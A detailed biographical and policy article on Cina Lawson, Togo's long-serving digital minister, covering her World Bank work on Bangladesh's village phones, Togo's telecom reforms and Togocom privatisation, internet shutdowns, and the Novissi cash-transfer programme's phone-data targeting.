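# Cina Lawson: education, career and work as Togo's digital minister

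## Education and career before government

Cina Lawson has been a minister in the government of Togo, in West Africa, since May 2010, starting as minister of posts and telecommunications. She is now Minister of Public Service Efficiency and Digital Transformation, according to *Commissioner — H.E. Cina Lawson*, a profile from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. In October 2026 she attended a World Bank summit on artificial intelligence in Seoul as minister for digital transformation, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). Before 2010 she worked in Washington, Paris and New York, first at the World Bank and then at two telecom companies.

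The same family has ruled Togo since 1967, when Gnassingbé Eyadéma, an army officer, took power. He died in office in 2005 and his son Faure Gnassingbé succeeded him. In *Question au Gouvernement n° 2544*, Jean Launay, a Socialist deputy in France's Assemblée nationale, told the French government that the son had seized power in April 2005 after a sham election, amid massacres, torture and rape. Launay spoke for an opposition party, and his wording reflects that. Faure Gnassingbé is still in power. In late June 2025, Togolese protested against arrests of government critics, electricity prices and a constitutional revision that had strengthened his hold on power. Civil society groups cited by Seneweb counted at least seven deaths.

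Lawson grew up in Paris because her parents had fled the Gnassingbé regime, which her father opposed. She told Harvard Kennedy School, where she had studied, that her family talked about politics a good deal, though for her "it was about policy not politics" (*2019 Recipient Public Service Award*). She has now served in Faure Gnassingbé's governments for sixteen years. The Harvard profile is the fullest account of her early life, but the school wrote it to honour a prizewinner and relied mostly on what she told them.

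### Studies in Paris and at Harvard

Lawson first studied at the Institut d'études politiques de Paris (Sciences Po), where many French politicians and senior civil servants train. She graduated from its economic and financial programme in 1996 and stayed for a DEA in applied economics, a postgraduate diploma that was then the first step towards a doctorate in France. Koba (2022), in *Cina Lawson gives it all for digital inclusion in Togo*, dates the diploma to 1997 and also lists a master's degree in history from the university of Paris-Nanterre in 1998.

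One of her professors at Sciences Po suggested she go on to the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy and government. A scholarship from the Harvard Club of France allowed her to attend, and she earned her Master in Public Policy in 2001.

Lawson appears to have started at the World Bank before she studied at Harvard, though short official biographies can suggest the reverse because they tend to list her jobs and degrees in separate paragraphs. Koba dates her start at the Bank to 1998, three years before her Harvard degree. The master's programme normally takes two years, so she probably enrolled in 1999, after about a year in Washington. It is unclear whether she then left the Bank, took leave or kept working for it part-time, and when she finally left.

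Lawson told Harvard Kennedy School that her time there was "fundamental" and had prepared her for the ministry, though she only realised this later, while working in telecoms. She specifically mentions leadership, saying that a minister cannot do everything alone and has to win people over to a shared aim rather than force them. She also values the alumni network. When she travelled to Japan for Togo and wanted to meet Japanese leaders, a fellow graduate arranged the meetings. She does not mention any course in economics or regulation, which is a little surprising given her work before and after the degree.

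### The World Bank and the village phones of Bangladesh

At the World Bank, Lawson worked in the information and communication technology department. According to Koba, she advised governments on telecom policy, regulatory reform and privatisation.

In many developing countries at that time, a single state company still ran the telephone network. Reform usually meant selling part of the company to private investors and letting rivals in. Once the company loses its legal monopoly, it is called the incumbent operator. A rival needs a licence, the state's permission to run a network or sell a service, normally granted for a fee and on conditions. It also needs interconnection, a link between its network and the incumbent's, because a phone that cannot reach most other phones is of little use. The incumbent has a strong incentive to refuse the link or overcharge for it, so there needs to be a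 regulator, a public body that sets the rules for all operators and can enforce them. Ideally, the regulator is independent of the ministry that owns the incumbent.

The only publication that shows Lawson working on these questions is a World Bank policy note from March 2000, *Bringing Cellular Phone Service to Rural Areas* (Lawson and Meyenn 2000). It examined how Grameen Telecom, an affiliate of the Bangladeshi microcredit lender Grameen Bank, had brought telephones to villages that the main network did not reach. Bangladesh then had only three phone lines per 1,000 people, according to the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for investing in private companies.

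The scheme rested on one shared phone per village, and it worked like this:

1. GrameenPhone, a commercial mobile operator, ran the network. Its owners were Telenor of Norway (51%), Grameen Telecom (35%), Marubeni of Japan (9.5%) and the American firm Gonofone (4.5%), as listed in Business Standard's *Cows To Cellphones, The Grameen Way*.
2. Grameen Telecom bought airtime from GrameenPhone in bulk and passed most of the saving on to the villages, according to The Communication Initiative's *Making Waves*. It also connected the phones and trained the women who would run them, as set out in teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.
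3. Grameen Bank lent a village woman, already one of its borrowers, the price of a handset. She bought the phone and it was hers.
4. She sold calls to her neighbours, who paid by the call. Out of the takings she covered her airtime and repaid the loan, and she kept the rest.

A consultancy, the TeleCommons Development Group, studied the pilot for Canada's aid agency in the same month that the World Bank note came out. *Grameen Telecom's Village Phone Programme in Rural Bangladesh* (2000) counted 950 village phones, which gave more than 65,000 people access to a telephone. That is about 68 people per phone, close to the average of 70 customers a month in the World Resources Institute's *What Works*. Sharing made the phones financially viable. A village phone brought in about $100 a month, against $30 for an urban one, according to The Communication Initiative's summary of the Canadian study.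 The women who ran the phones cleared about $40 a month, according to *Studi Kasus H*, a case study that the ITU edited. Villagers had good reason to pay for a call because it replaced a trip to the city that could cost two to eight times as much, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Penetration, the industry's favourite measure, is the number of subscriptions or users as a share of the population, and it can be misleading. Mobile penetration in Togo rose from 33% in 2010 to 78% in 2021, according to ITU's *Her Excellency Cina Lawson*. If these figures count subscriptions, a person with two SIM cards counts twice, so they may overstate how many people have a phone. In rural Bangladesh, penetration understated access to phones because one subscription served a whole village.

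Lawson and Meyenn attribute the scheme's success to strong rural demand, the Grameen name, the bank's facilities and in-kind support, the large number of Bangladeshis working abroad whose families wanted to talk to them, and the country's very dense population. A mobile mast of the type GrameenPhone used covers a radius of only 15 to 20 km, so each connection costs less when more customers live within that range. Most of these advantages were specific to Bangladesh. A government elsewhere could copy the loan and the handset, but it would have no Grameen Bank with an existing base of village borrowers, and probably far fewer people around each mast.

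In the note, Lawson and Meyenn name two obstacles that held the scheme back: trouble interconnecting with the incumbent's network, and a regulatory framework without the strength or independence to set fair rules for every operator. The incumbent, the Bangladesh Telegraph and Telephone Board, was a state monopoly in fixed lines. According to the slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, its unwillingness to link mobile phones to the fixed network limited how far the rural service could spread. The Canadian study also counted regulation among the constraints.

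It is hard to say how much damage this did. In 1998, with 50 villages connected, GrameenPhone director Iqbal Quadir told Business Standard that he expected 5,000 by the end of the following year. In March 2000, the pilot had 950 phones. A hostile incumbent may explain part of that gap, but so may the usual delays in putting up masts, or Quadir's optimism. The obstacles did not stop the scheme from growing in the long run. London's *Connecting the Rural Poor to the World* reports that the organisers had planned for 40,000 village phones by the end of 2002, and that by 2006 the scheme had more than 233,000 in 50,000 villages.

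In the abstract of their World Bank note, Lawson and Meyenn credit Grameen Telecom with reaching "nearly 3 million poor villages", which must be a slip, because the IFC put the number of villages in all Bangladesh at 60,000. Even 3 million villagers would be far more than the 65,000 people in the Canadian count. The IFC had also lent GrameenPhone $16.7 million and bought shares worth $1.57 million, a stake of about 3% according to IFC's *Grameen Phone II*. Lawson and Meyenn were therefore writing for one part of the World Bank Group about a company that another part had financed, and the obstacles they name in the abstract are the incumbent and the regulator, not anything GrameenPhone did. That doesn't make them wrong, and the incumbent is also blamed in the slides at MIT, which draw on a separate case study.

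The note was not widely cited. The economics database IDEAS lists only one citation, in a 2009 study of mobile coverage in sub-Saharan Africa by the economists Piet Buys, Susmita Dasgupta, Timothy Thomas and David Wheeler. Ten years after the note appeared, Lawson became the minister responsible for telecoms in Togo, which had a state-owned incumbent of its own.

The village phones also predate mobile money, on which much of her later work depends. Mobile money is an account with a phone operator that lets users make and receive payments by phone without a bank. In the Bangladeshi scheme, people used the phone for calls, and an ordinary lender with branches provided the finance. In Togo, the share of people using mobile money rose from 1% in 2013 to 57% in 2021, according to the ITU biography.

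### Alcatel, Orange and the invitation to govern

After the World Bank, Lawson moved to the commercial side of the telecom industry. She worked in Paris as a consultant for Alcatel, a French maker of telecom equipment, and in New York for Orange, the international brand of France Télécom. Some biographies list this second employer as "France Telecom" and others as "Orange" because the company only took Orange as its name in 2013. France Télécom was the incumbent operator in France and a former state monopoly.

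The sources disagree on whether Lawson worked first at Alcatel in Paris or in New York. Both ITU biographies put Alcatel first, while the World Bank's *Cina Lawson*, a speaker's biography, puts New York first. The World Bank's order is almost certainly wrong. Harvard Kennedy School places her at Orange in Manhattan in 2009, and according to Koba, she worked for France Télécom until 2010, the year she joined the government, which leaves no time for a later job in Paris.

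Her starting date at Orange is less certain. Koba gives 2005, while other accounts give 2006. In either case, she had very probably left her previous employer, Alcatel, before it merged with the American firm Lucent at the end of 2006. Most biographies use the later name, Alcatel-Lucent. There are no firm dates for her time at Alcatel, which presumably fell between her Harvard degree in 2001 and her move to New York.

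At Orange, Lawson was manager of corporate strategy and business development. According to Harvard Kennedy School, she developed data infrastructure services for public bodies and companies served by Orange Business Services, the group's arm for large customers. By 2009 she had seen telecoms from the perspective of government regulators, an equipment supplier and a network operator. Her published biographies list no work in Togo before then.

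That year Lawson met Faure Gnassingbé for the first time, when he came to New York for the United Nations General Assembly. They discussed the problems and prospects of telecoms in West Africa. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he remembered the conversation after his re-election in 2010 and asked her to join his government. Bloomberg News' *Harvard Grad Seeks Investor to Help Togo Slash Internet Costs* dates the invitation to 2009. Gnassingbé may have raised the idea at their first meeting and made a formal offer after the election, or the reporter may have confused the meeting with the invitation. Harvard's account is more detailed and fits better with her appointment in May 2010 under Prime Minister Gilbert Houngbo.

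Lawson, an exile's daughter, has explained only indirectly why she accepted her appointment. She comes closest in her remark about policy and politics, where she presents public service as a matter of what one can contribute, separate from the quarrel that drove her family abroad. Critics of the regime would reply that a minister cannot separate the two, because a capable technocrat lends credibility to the government she serves. Harvard's profile does not address that objection or record what her father thought of the appointment.

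## The ministry's changing remit and the telecom market

Lawson has served in every Togolese cabinet since 28 May 2010, under five titles. At first she oversaw little more than the post office and the telephone companies. Her current portfolio covers how other ministries deal with the public.

| From | Portfolio | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2010 | Posts and Telecommunications | Her first portfolio |
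| 17 September 2013 | Posts and Digital Economy | "Digital economy" replaced "telecommunications" |
| January 2019 | Posts, Digital Economy and Technological Innovation | Added innovation, which the industry ministry held in 2012 |
| 1 October 2020 | Digital Economy and Digital Transformation | Dropped posts and innovation from the title |
| 8 October 2025 | Public Service Efficiency and Digital Transformation | Added the efficiency of public services, dropped "digital economy" |

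Biographies are unreliable on Lawson's ministerial titles. Some give a later title for 2010, and others use an outdated one. Koba still called her minister of postal affairs and digital economy in May 2022, more than a year and a half after postal affairs had been removed from the title. Decrees are a better check because each one opens with a list of earlier texts and their dates. A decree in the Journal officiel de la République togolaise (2012) cites the government of 28 May 2010, the Government of Togo's *Décret portant sur les régimes juridiques applicables aux activités de communications électroniques* (2014) cites that of 17 September 2013, and a later decree by the Government of Togo (2024) cites that of 1 October 2020.

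The 2012 decree also sets out the structure of Lawson's first ministry. It had directorates for posts, telecommunications and computing, and no regional offices. It also oversaw the regulator, the post office, the fixed-line company Togo Telecom and the mobile company Togo Cellulaire, known as Togocel. The regulator therefore came under the same ministry as the incumbent operator it was supposed to regulate. Lawson had criticised a similar lack of independence in her World Bank note on Bangladesh.

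The 2013 name change probably made little difference to her work, since her ministry still prepared the 2014 decree on telecom licences. The 2019 change was more substantial. According to Togo First, a Togolese business news site, the change allowed her to promote new technology and the creation of tech hubs. Financial Afrik reported that she was one of eleven ministers who kept their jobs in October 2020, so the shorter title was not a demotion. She apparently kept that title in the August 2024 cabinet.

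The October 2025 government was the first under a constitution promulgated in May 2024, which gave the head of the cabinet the central executive role. Faure Gnassingbé took that post. The opposition regards the new system as a way to keep him in power beyond his four presidential terms, according to APA News.

Lawson's new, expanded portfolio was partly a response to poor monitoring and poor coordination between ministries. The government had completed 68.79% of its previous roadmap of 42 projects and reforms. Officials blamed the shortfall on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and insecurity in the region, while analysts also pointed to gaps in coordination and monitoring, according to Togo First's *Togo rolls out new roadmap to improve policy coordination and spending efficiency* (2026).

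The civil service portfolio stayed with Gnassingbé's office when Lawson's remit changed, according to APA News. A CIA list of the government makes it look as if she runs the civil service too, because it has a stray comma after "Public Service". One of her early tasks in the new role was to put the energy ministry's procedures online. She still works on networks and maps. In April 2026 she presented to the cabinet a single office for mapping infrastructure and a positioning network accurate to the centimetre, according to Togolese government minutes.

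### Opening the market

Togo had begun to liberalise telecoms twelve years before Lawson took office. According to the ITU, a law of February 1998 created a regulator, a system of licences and rules on interconnection. The same reform split the state's post and telecoms office into two state companies, one of them Togo Telecom. When Lawson took office, the market was legally open, but a state-owned incumbent still dominated it.

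The main reform of her early years as minister was the Government of Togo's *Loi n° 2012-018 du 17.12.2012 sur les communications électroniques* (2012). It sorts telecom businesses by how much permission they need. The strictest category is the individual licence, which applies to anyone who runs a public network or sells telephone service to the public. The other categories, from stricter to looser, are authorisation, declaration, and activities that anyone may start freely. A small internet business should therefore not face the same procedure as a national mobile operator. Parliament amended thirteen articles only two months later, including the one on licences, which suggests that the first version was rushed.

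The law also created a new regulator, the Autorité de régulation des communications électroniques et des postes (ARCEP). ARCEP's *L'œil du Régulateur* (2021) describes the regulator's mission as ensuring fair competition and widening access.

Putting the law into practice took years. The government issued decrees on licensing and interconnection in March and April 2014, but the decree on ARCEP's organisation followed only in November 2015. An agency to manage radio frequencies came in 2016. The old regulator presumably carried on in the meantime, but an operator that wanted to challenge the incumbent in 2013 or 2014 faced incomplete rules.

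In June 2017, Lawson awarded internet provider licences to two new competitors, Teolis and GVA Togo, the latter a subsidiary of the French media group Vivendi. Teolis launched its first offers in February 2018, for business customers only, over a 4G radio network. The two licences brought competition in home and office internet, but for mobile calls customers still had to choose between Togocel and its private rival Moov.

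Both mobile operators obtained 4G licences in 2018. That November the ministry set minimum quality thresholds for 2G, 3G and 4G service. A regulator can't enforce such thresholds without measurements, but Togo's regulator didn't issue its decision on the data that operators must hand over until January 2020, more than a year later (ARCEP, 2020).

### The sale of Togocom

In July 2017 the government created a holding company, Togocom, for Togo Telecom and Togocel. It announced in 2018 that it would privatise the group and launched an international tender in 2019. On 6 November 2019 it accepted an offer from Agou Holding, a consortium of the Malagasy telecom and energy group Axian and the private equity firm Emerging Capital Partners, which invests in Africa.

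The government's communiqué, which appeared as Financial Afrik's *Un nouveau chapitre dans la transformation digitale du Togo* (2019), gives the terms:

- Agou Holding acquired 51% of Togocom, and the state kept 49%.
- The deal valued the whole business at more than 210 billion CFA francs, or about €320 million.
- The consortium said it would invest €245 million over seven years, an average of €35 million a year.

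The communiqué does not state what the buyers paid. TeleGeography's *Behind the Madagascan Company in the Hunt for Africa’s Telecom Assets* gives $180.6 million for the stake. That is almost exactly 51% of the €320 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the figure may have been calculated from the published valuation rather than taken from a record of the payment. The valuation was an enterprise value, which normally includes a company's debts. If Togocom had debts, 51% of its shares would have cost less than 51% of the valuation.

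An order from Lawson's ministry, also dated 6 November 2019, renewed Togo Telecom's licence and authorised the change of control at both companies. According to Togo First, the new licence runs until 2036, so the buyers acquired a business licensed for about another seventeen years. In the communiqué, Lawson said the sale would make Togo the leading telecom market in the region. The communiqué also describes the tender as rigorous and transparent, but does not name any of the losing bidders.

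The strongest argument for the sale is that Togocom needed money and expertise that the state did not have. Axian already ran Telma, the former state operator in Madagascar, and had about 10 million mobile customers. The main argument against the sale is that it did not create competition. Togocom remained the market leader, and its new private majority owner had an interest in protecting that position. The state's conflict of interest shrank but remained, because it kept 49% of the profits while granting licences and appointing the people in charge of the regulator.

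The buyers quickly delivered on at least one promise. The communiqué had set out a plan to make Togo the first country in the region with 5G, and Togocom launched a commercial 5G network on 27 November 2020. Axian (2020) announced the launch and cited virtual classrooms and robotised surgery as future uses. Most customers probably needed something more basic. In 2024, five years after the sale, the IFC, together with Société Générale and Ecobank, arranged a €55 million loan for Togocom to modernise its equipment, extend its fibre network and speed up its 4G rollout, which was still unfinished.

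The loan also shows that the "investment" in the communiqué need not have been the buyers' own money. Togocom itself borrowed the €55 million, and the state still owned 49% of the company. If the loan counts towards the promised €245 million, it makes up more than a fifth of that sum. The investment plan runs from 2020 to 2026, according to an IFC project disclosure, so a full audit of what the consortium spent should soon be possible and would be worth publishing.

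The communiqué also promised a "refonte", or overhaul, of tariffs, but the promise is hard to test because it didn't say whether prices would fall or by how much. Togocom's dispute with ARCEP over "Wi-Fi zones" in early 2023 is a better indication of how the company treated poorer customers. In these zones, small traders buy an internet connection and resell access to people nearby. Togocom called this illicit and announced it would gradually disconnect the traders. On 15 February ARCEP publicly contradicted the company, saying the business was lawful under the 2012 law and the 2014 licensing decree, according to Togonyigba (2023).

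Wi-Fi zones work much like the village phones of Bangladesh. An operator may lose sales when customers share a connection, so it has a reason to object. ARCEP's response supports the case for Lawson's reforms, since the regulator used the 2012 law against a company that the state partly owned. But this is only one case, and ARCEP made a public statement, which is easier for a regulator than imposing a fine.

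### Fibre, 5G and the Equiano cable

The state also built networks of its own. In 2015 Lawson negotiated a fibre network of about 250 km in Lomé, the capital, to connect government offices, hospitals and universities. The Wifi Campus programme followed in 2018 for public universities and teaching hospitals in Lomé and the northern city of Kara. In 2019 the government set up a state company, the Société d'infrastructures numériques (SIN), and put it in charge of the government network. Work also began that year on a 12.2 billion CFA franc (about €19 million) data centre in Lomé, which the World Bank financed in full, according to Togo First.

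Fibre inside the country is of limited use if the link to the rest of the world is slow or expensive. On 18 March 2022 Google's Equiano cable, which runs along the Atlantic coast from Portugal to South Africa, came ashore in Togo, its first landing point in Africa. To manage it, Lawson's ministry used a joint venture, the form it had already chosen for cybersecurity. The arrangement works as follows:

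1. SIN holds digital infrastructure on behalf of the state.
2. CSquared, a private wholesale company that began as a Google project, brings experience of running fibre networks in other African countries.
3. The two own a Togolese company, CSquared Woezon, with 56% for CSquared and 44% for SIN.
4. CSquared Woezon sells capacity on the cable to telecom operators and internet providers, which then sell internet access to the public.

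This structure deals with a problem that the Togocom sale left open. An incumbent that owns the only good international link can overcharge its rivals or keep them waiting. A wholesaler earns its money from those rivals, so it has a reason to serve all of them. It could still charge too much, because a company with the newest cable in a small country has few competitors. The state's 44% stake gives it a share of the profit and a say in the company, but leaves control with CSquared.

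Two consultancies, Africa Practice and Genesis Analytics, forecast that the Equiano cable would add about 37,000 jobs and $351 million to Togo's economic output between 2022 and 2025. Such figures are often quoted as if they were measured results, but they come from modelling what cheaper and faster internet might do, and they depend heavily on how much of the savings operators pass on to customers. A proper test would compare retail internet prices and speeds in Togo before and after 2022 with those in neighbouring countries without the cable.

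### How many people are online

Lawson's official biographies cite the growth of mobile internet in Togo. According to ITU (2023), penetration rose from 1% in 2010 to 74% in 2021. ITU credits the increase to her leadership and says that most of the population now has access.

The 74% figure for mobile internet almost certainly overstates how many people are online. The same biography puts mobile telephony at 78% in 2021. If both numbers measured people, about 95% of those with a mobile phone would also have been using mobile internet, which is implausible in a country where many people still had basic handsets. More likely, the 74% counts SIM cards that used some data. People with two cards would then inflate it, and someone who had bought a small data bundle once might count as much as a daily user.

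The World Bank's development indicators put the share of Togolese who used the internet, on any device, at roughly a third in the early 2020s, when the official biography described three quarters of the population as connected. That was still a large increase from a few per cent in 2010.

Lawson's contribution to the real growth is harder to determine. Internet use in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole reached a similar level over the same period, as smartphones became cheaper and operators everywhere built 3G and 4G networks. Growth from a starting point of 1% would also look large under any minister, because in 2010 mobile internet had barely begun in the region.

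The timing is another reason for caution. Equiano landed after the period the 74% covers, so it can't have contributed. The Togocom sale came only two years before that period ended, and 5G only one. The measures that could have had an effect by 2021 are mainly the 2012 law, the new providers of 2017 and the 4G licences of 2018, and they may well have helped. But if Lawson's policies explained the increase, Togo should have grown faster than comparable neighbours, and the regional figures show little sign of that.

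### Internet shutdowns

The government also cut off internet access during large protests for presidential term limits in September 2017, first for several days from the 5th and again later in the month. Lawson was minister of posts and digital economy at the time.

Amnesty International Togo, several other organisations and a journalist took the state to the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The government argued that it had acted to protect national security. In June 2020 the court ruled that the shutdown had violated the applicants' freedom of expression. The judges accepted that security can sometimes justify restrictions, but found that no Togolese law provided for this one. They ordered the state to pay 2 million CFA francs (about €3,000) in compensation and to take steps to prevent a repetition.

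The ruling was against the state, not any individual minister, and it is unclear what part Lawson played in the decision to disconnect customers. Her ministry was certainly connected to Togo Telecom and Togocel, which the state still owned outright in 2017 and which the 2012 decree had placed under her ministry. The order could have come from the presidency or the security services, with or without her agreement. Whether or not she opposed it, she stayed in the government afterwards.

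The sale of Togocom does not seem to have prevented shutdowns, even though a private owner loses money whenever the network is down. On the evening of the presidential election of 22 February 2020, three months after the sale, users lost access to WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Telegram. In late June 2025, during the protests over arrests and the new constitution, there were again reports of blocked or very slow social networks. A private operator needs a state licence to stay in business, so refusing a government order is risky.

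## Payments by phone and the Novissi cash programme

Lawson's ministry was moving money by phone before the pandemic. AgriPME paid farm subsidies into electronic wallets, and Eco CCP was a savings account that customers managed by mobile phone. Both had obvious users. Novissi, the emergency cash programme that Togo launched in April 2020, was harder to run because the government had to find hundreds of thousands of people who had lost their income and pay them without meeting them in person.

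### Registration by phone and the voter roll

Togo had no register of poor households when the lockdowns began, and its last census, from 2011, didn't cover income or wealth. The country did have a voter roll, updated in late 2019, that recorded where people lived and what work they did. The government used this roll to set up the programme in ten days. *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap* reports that the roll held about 3.6 million names, three times as many as the national identity database. Gay wrote the brief for the International Budget Partnership, which campaigns for open public finances.

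The first phase worked like this:

1. An applicant dialled in from any mobile phone, including the most basic kind, and entered a few details and a voter card number.
2. The system looked up the card on the voter roll. It accepted people who were on the roll in an eligible area, at first Greater Lomé, and had declared an informal occupation, such as vendor, hairdresser or taxi driver.
3. The phone companies credited the applicant's mobile money account in two instalments a month. Women received 12,250 CFA francs a month (about €19) and men 10,500 (€16).
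4. The recipient spent the money by phone or exchanged it for cash, for example with postal workers at local markets.

The government paid women more because they often support children or elderly relatives. It also hoped to draw them into mobile money, which 28% of men but only 20% of women used in 2017, as Gay notes. INCLUDE (2020) adds in a policy brief that women carried a heavier burden of care during the pandemic.

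Demand overwhelmed the system on the first day. Lawson later said that the ministry had planned for 2 million registration attempts a day and got 11 million, which blocked the server. Her remarks appear in *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (NK, 2026), a hostile opinion piece on the Togolese website Icilome. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), the main study of the programme, reports 4.4 million attempts. Even the lower figure exceeds the number of people on the voter roll, so many must have dialled repeatedly.

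The occupation rule suited its purpose of helping people whom the lockdown had put out of work. It would have been a bad way to find the poorest Togolese, most of whom farm. When Aiken and colleagues simulated using it for a national anti-poverty programme, it reached fewer of the poorest people than a lottery would have.

The government later extended the first phase to Tchaoudjo, a prefecture in central Togo. In the summer of 2020, it also opened Novissi to every voter in the canton of Soudou after a local outbreak. About 5,800 people received money there.

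### Finding the poorest by satellite and phone

In November 2020 the programme moved to the countryside, and its aim changed to reaching the poorest people in the poorest places. Togo has 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The government now selected recipients in two stages.

In the first stage, researchers selected places using public estimates of wealth for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 km, which a machine-learning model had derived from satellite images. They averaged the estimates by canton, giving more weight to squares where more people lived, and the 100 cantons with the lowest averages became eligible. The estimates are rough, as their correlation with consumption in a household survey was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match.

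The second stage selected the people using phone metadata, which are operators' records of when, where and how a phone is used. These records don't include the content of calls or messages.

1. In September 2020, Togo's statistics institute interviewed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone about their household and possessions.
2. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much each person could consume per day.
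3. They matched each person to the phone's records and summarised these in roughly a thousand measures, such as the number of contacts, calls at night, mobile money balances and the towers that carried the calls.
4. A machine-learning model learned which patterns went with poverty. Location mattered a great deal.
5. The model then scored every subscriber on both networks. Applicants in the 100 cantons qualified if their estimated consumption was below about $1.25 a day.

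Women then received 8,620 CFA francs a month and men 7,450, both for five months, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty policies.

Lawson's ministry ran the platform, and the government set the two aims and chose the number 100. Aiken and her colleagues at Berkeley, Mannheim and Northwestern, not the ministry, developed the algorithm that made Novissi famous. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, helped finance and run the rural payments, and sent a small team to gather information on communities that the voter roll and phone records might miss. Gay traces the process back to a conversation between an adviser to the president and the economist Esther Duflo. Lawson can fairly take credit for the speed of the first phase and for working with outside researchers.

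### How accurate was the model?

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with other ways of spending the same budget, which was enough for 29% of registrants. The key measure was the exclusion error, the share of people who should receive aid but would not. It was 53% for the phone model and 59% to 78% for the alternatives that were feasible in Togo at the time.

The table shows how many people each method reaches out of every 100 who belong to the poorest 29%.

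| Selection method | 100 poorest cantons | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone metadata with machine learning | 47 | 50 |
| Farm workers first | 41 | 52 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 39 | 45 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33 | 48 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32 | 40 |
| Lottery | 30 | 29 |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 22 | 24 |

In the rural programme, the model identified 8 more of every 100 people in the poorest 29% than prefecture targeting, which a government can do with a map, and 14 more than canton targeting. This was a real gain, but the model still missed more than half of the group. About 53 of every 100 people it selected were outside the poorest 29%. That error was probably less serious than it sounds, because 76% of the people in the phone survey were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so many of these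 recipients were poor too.

I'd put more weight on the second row than the study does. The government never considered paying farm workers first, but that rule came within 6 people of the model in the rural programme, slightly beat it nationally, and needs no phone records.

There are also reasons to treat the 47 as approximate. A phone interview can't measure consumption properly, so the researchers estimated it from each household's assets and make-up and used that estimate to define "poorest". The estimate explains about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explains only 17%. The researchers who built the model also evaluated it, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the phone records are confidential. However, the model still did better than the geographic methods when the researchers ran the national simulation with actual consumption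 data. Its lead over canton targeting was only 2 people in that simulation, but the lead was larger when they included only rural households.

In the national simulation, methods that need a full social registry, with up-to-date information on every household, reached 54 to 63 of every 100, compared with 50 for the phone model. The top figure is probably too optimistic because it is based on a poverty formula fitted to the same population it is used on, and such formulas become less accurate over time. Togo had no such registry and couldn't have built one during the pandemic.

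The phone model also becomes less accurate over time. When the model and phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which would cancel most of the gain over prefecture targeting. A government that keeps using this method therefore has to keep paying for new surveys, which makes it more expensive than it looks.

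### The people Novissi missed

The test covers only people with a phone. In the 2018–2019 household survey, half of rural Togolese had one, including 71% of rural men and 33% of rural women. Several people could register from one handset if each had their own SIM card and voter card, which must have helped. Still, any woman who couldn't register could not receive the higher payment for women.

Voter registration was a smaller barrier, since the roll covered between 83% and 98% of adults, depending on which population estimate is right. But people who had never registered to vote could not enrol in the programme.

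Far more people missed out at registration. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up and that 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. This implies that only about 29% of these voters completed registration. Some of the others may not have needed the money, and those who tried were somewhat poorer than average. But many probably never heard of the programme or couldn't follow the menus. About 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no matching phone records, so the model could not score them.

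Radio advertising and help with the phone menus might therefore have done as much for the rural poor as a better algorithm. The model also did better among people who had a voter card and managed to register, identifying 61% of the poorest in that group.

### Did the money help?

The same researchers ran a randomised trial of the rural payments and published it in the *Journal of Development Economics* in June 2025 as *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*. The trial covered 49,083 eligible people. Of these, 27,673 chosen at random received monthly payments from November 2020. The other 21,410 received the same total as a lump sum from June 2021, without knowing about it beforehand. Interviewers phoned participants in May 2021, when only the first group had been paid.

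Food security rose by 0.064 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ from one another), mental health by 0.072 and people's view of their own economic position by 0.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.07 moves a person from the middle of the group to a little under the 53rd percentile. The money helped a little, about as much as one would expect from $13 to $15.50 a month. Women received about 15% more than men, but the researchers detected no difference in how much they benefited. The effects on food security and mental health were larger in Savanes, the northernmost region, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

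They also checked whether phone metadata could replace the interviews and found that it couldn't. A model trained on data from before the programme detected no meaningful effect on welfare. A model trained on later data detected small gains in mental health (0.030) and access to health care (0.031), but not the improvement in food security. People who received money did use their phones slightly more, so the records contained some trace of the payments. The researchers argue that phone records can help tell a poorer person from a richer one, but that a small, temporary improvement in the life of someone who remains poor is much harder to detect.

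The ministry could select and pay people entirely by phone, but it still needed interviews to find out whether the payments worked. The trial also provides no direct evidence about the first phase, which reached most of Novissi's recipients and was designed by the government largely without the researchers.

### Privacy

The phone records were sensitive because they listed who called whom, when, for how long and through which tower, as well as mobile money transfers and their amounts. The researchers replaced each phone number with a code and kept the data on secure university servers, but they acknowledge that it is often still possible to identify some people in such data. Survey participants consented before the researchers matched their answers to their phone records. The model, however, scored all 5.83 million subscribers active on the two networks between March and September 2020.

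Zoe Kahn and several colleagues, including Aiken, interviewed rural Togolese for *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* shortly after the rural phase of Novissi began. The villagers' privacy concerns differed from those that experts usually raise, such as surveillance and the concentration of power. That is a good reason to ask people before designing such a programme, but the experts' concerns still matter, since villagers can hardly object to an inference they don't know a model has made. Togo's government has cut off the internet during protests, so it is reasonable to ask who else could obtain people's phone records.

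### Reconciling the totals

Novissi cost $33.9 million in 2020 and 2021, according to the World Bank's *Togo Social Assistance Transformation for Resilience Program Fiduciary Systems Assessment* (2023). The usual figure for recipients is some 920,000. Gay's count is lower:

- 567,002 people in the first phase, for 11.36 billion CFA francs
- 5,850 people in Soudou
- 202,339 people in a government round in February and March 2021, for 1.41 billion CFA francs

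These add up to about 775,000 people, or 145,000 too few. Gay's list appears to leave out the rural payments with GiveDirectly, and the dollar amounts are consistent with that. Her two amounts come to roughly $22 million, about $12 million less than the World Bank's total. Five monthly rural payments were worth $65 to $78 per person, so paying 145,000 people would take around $10 million. Running costs could account for the rest.

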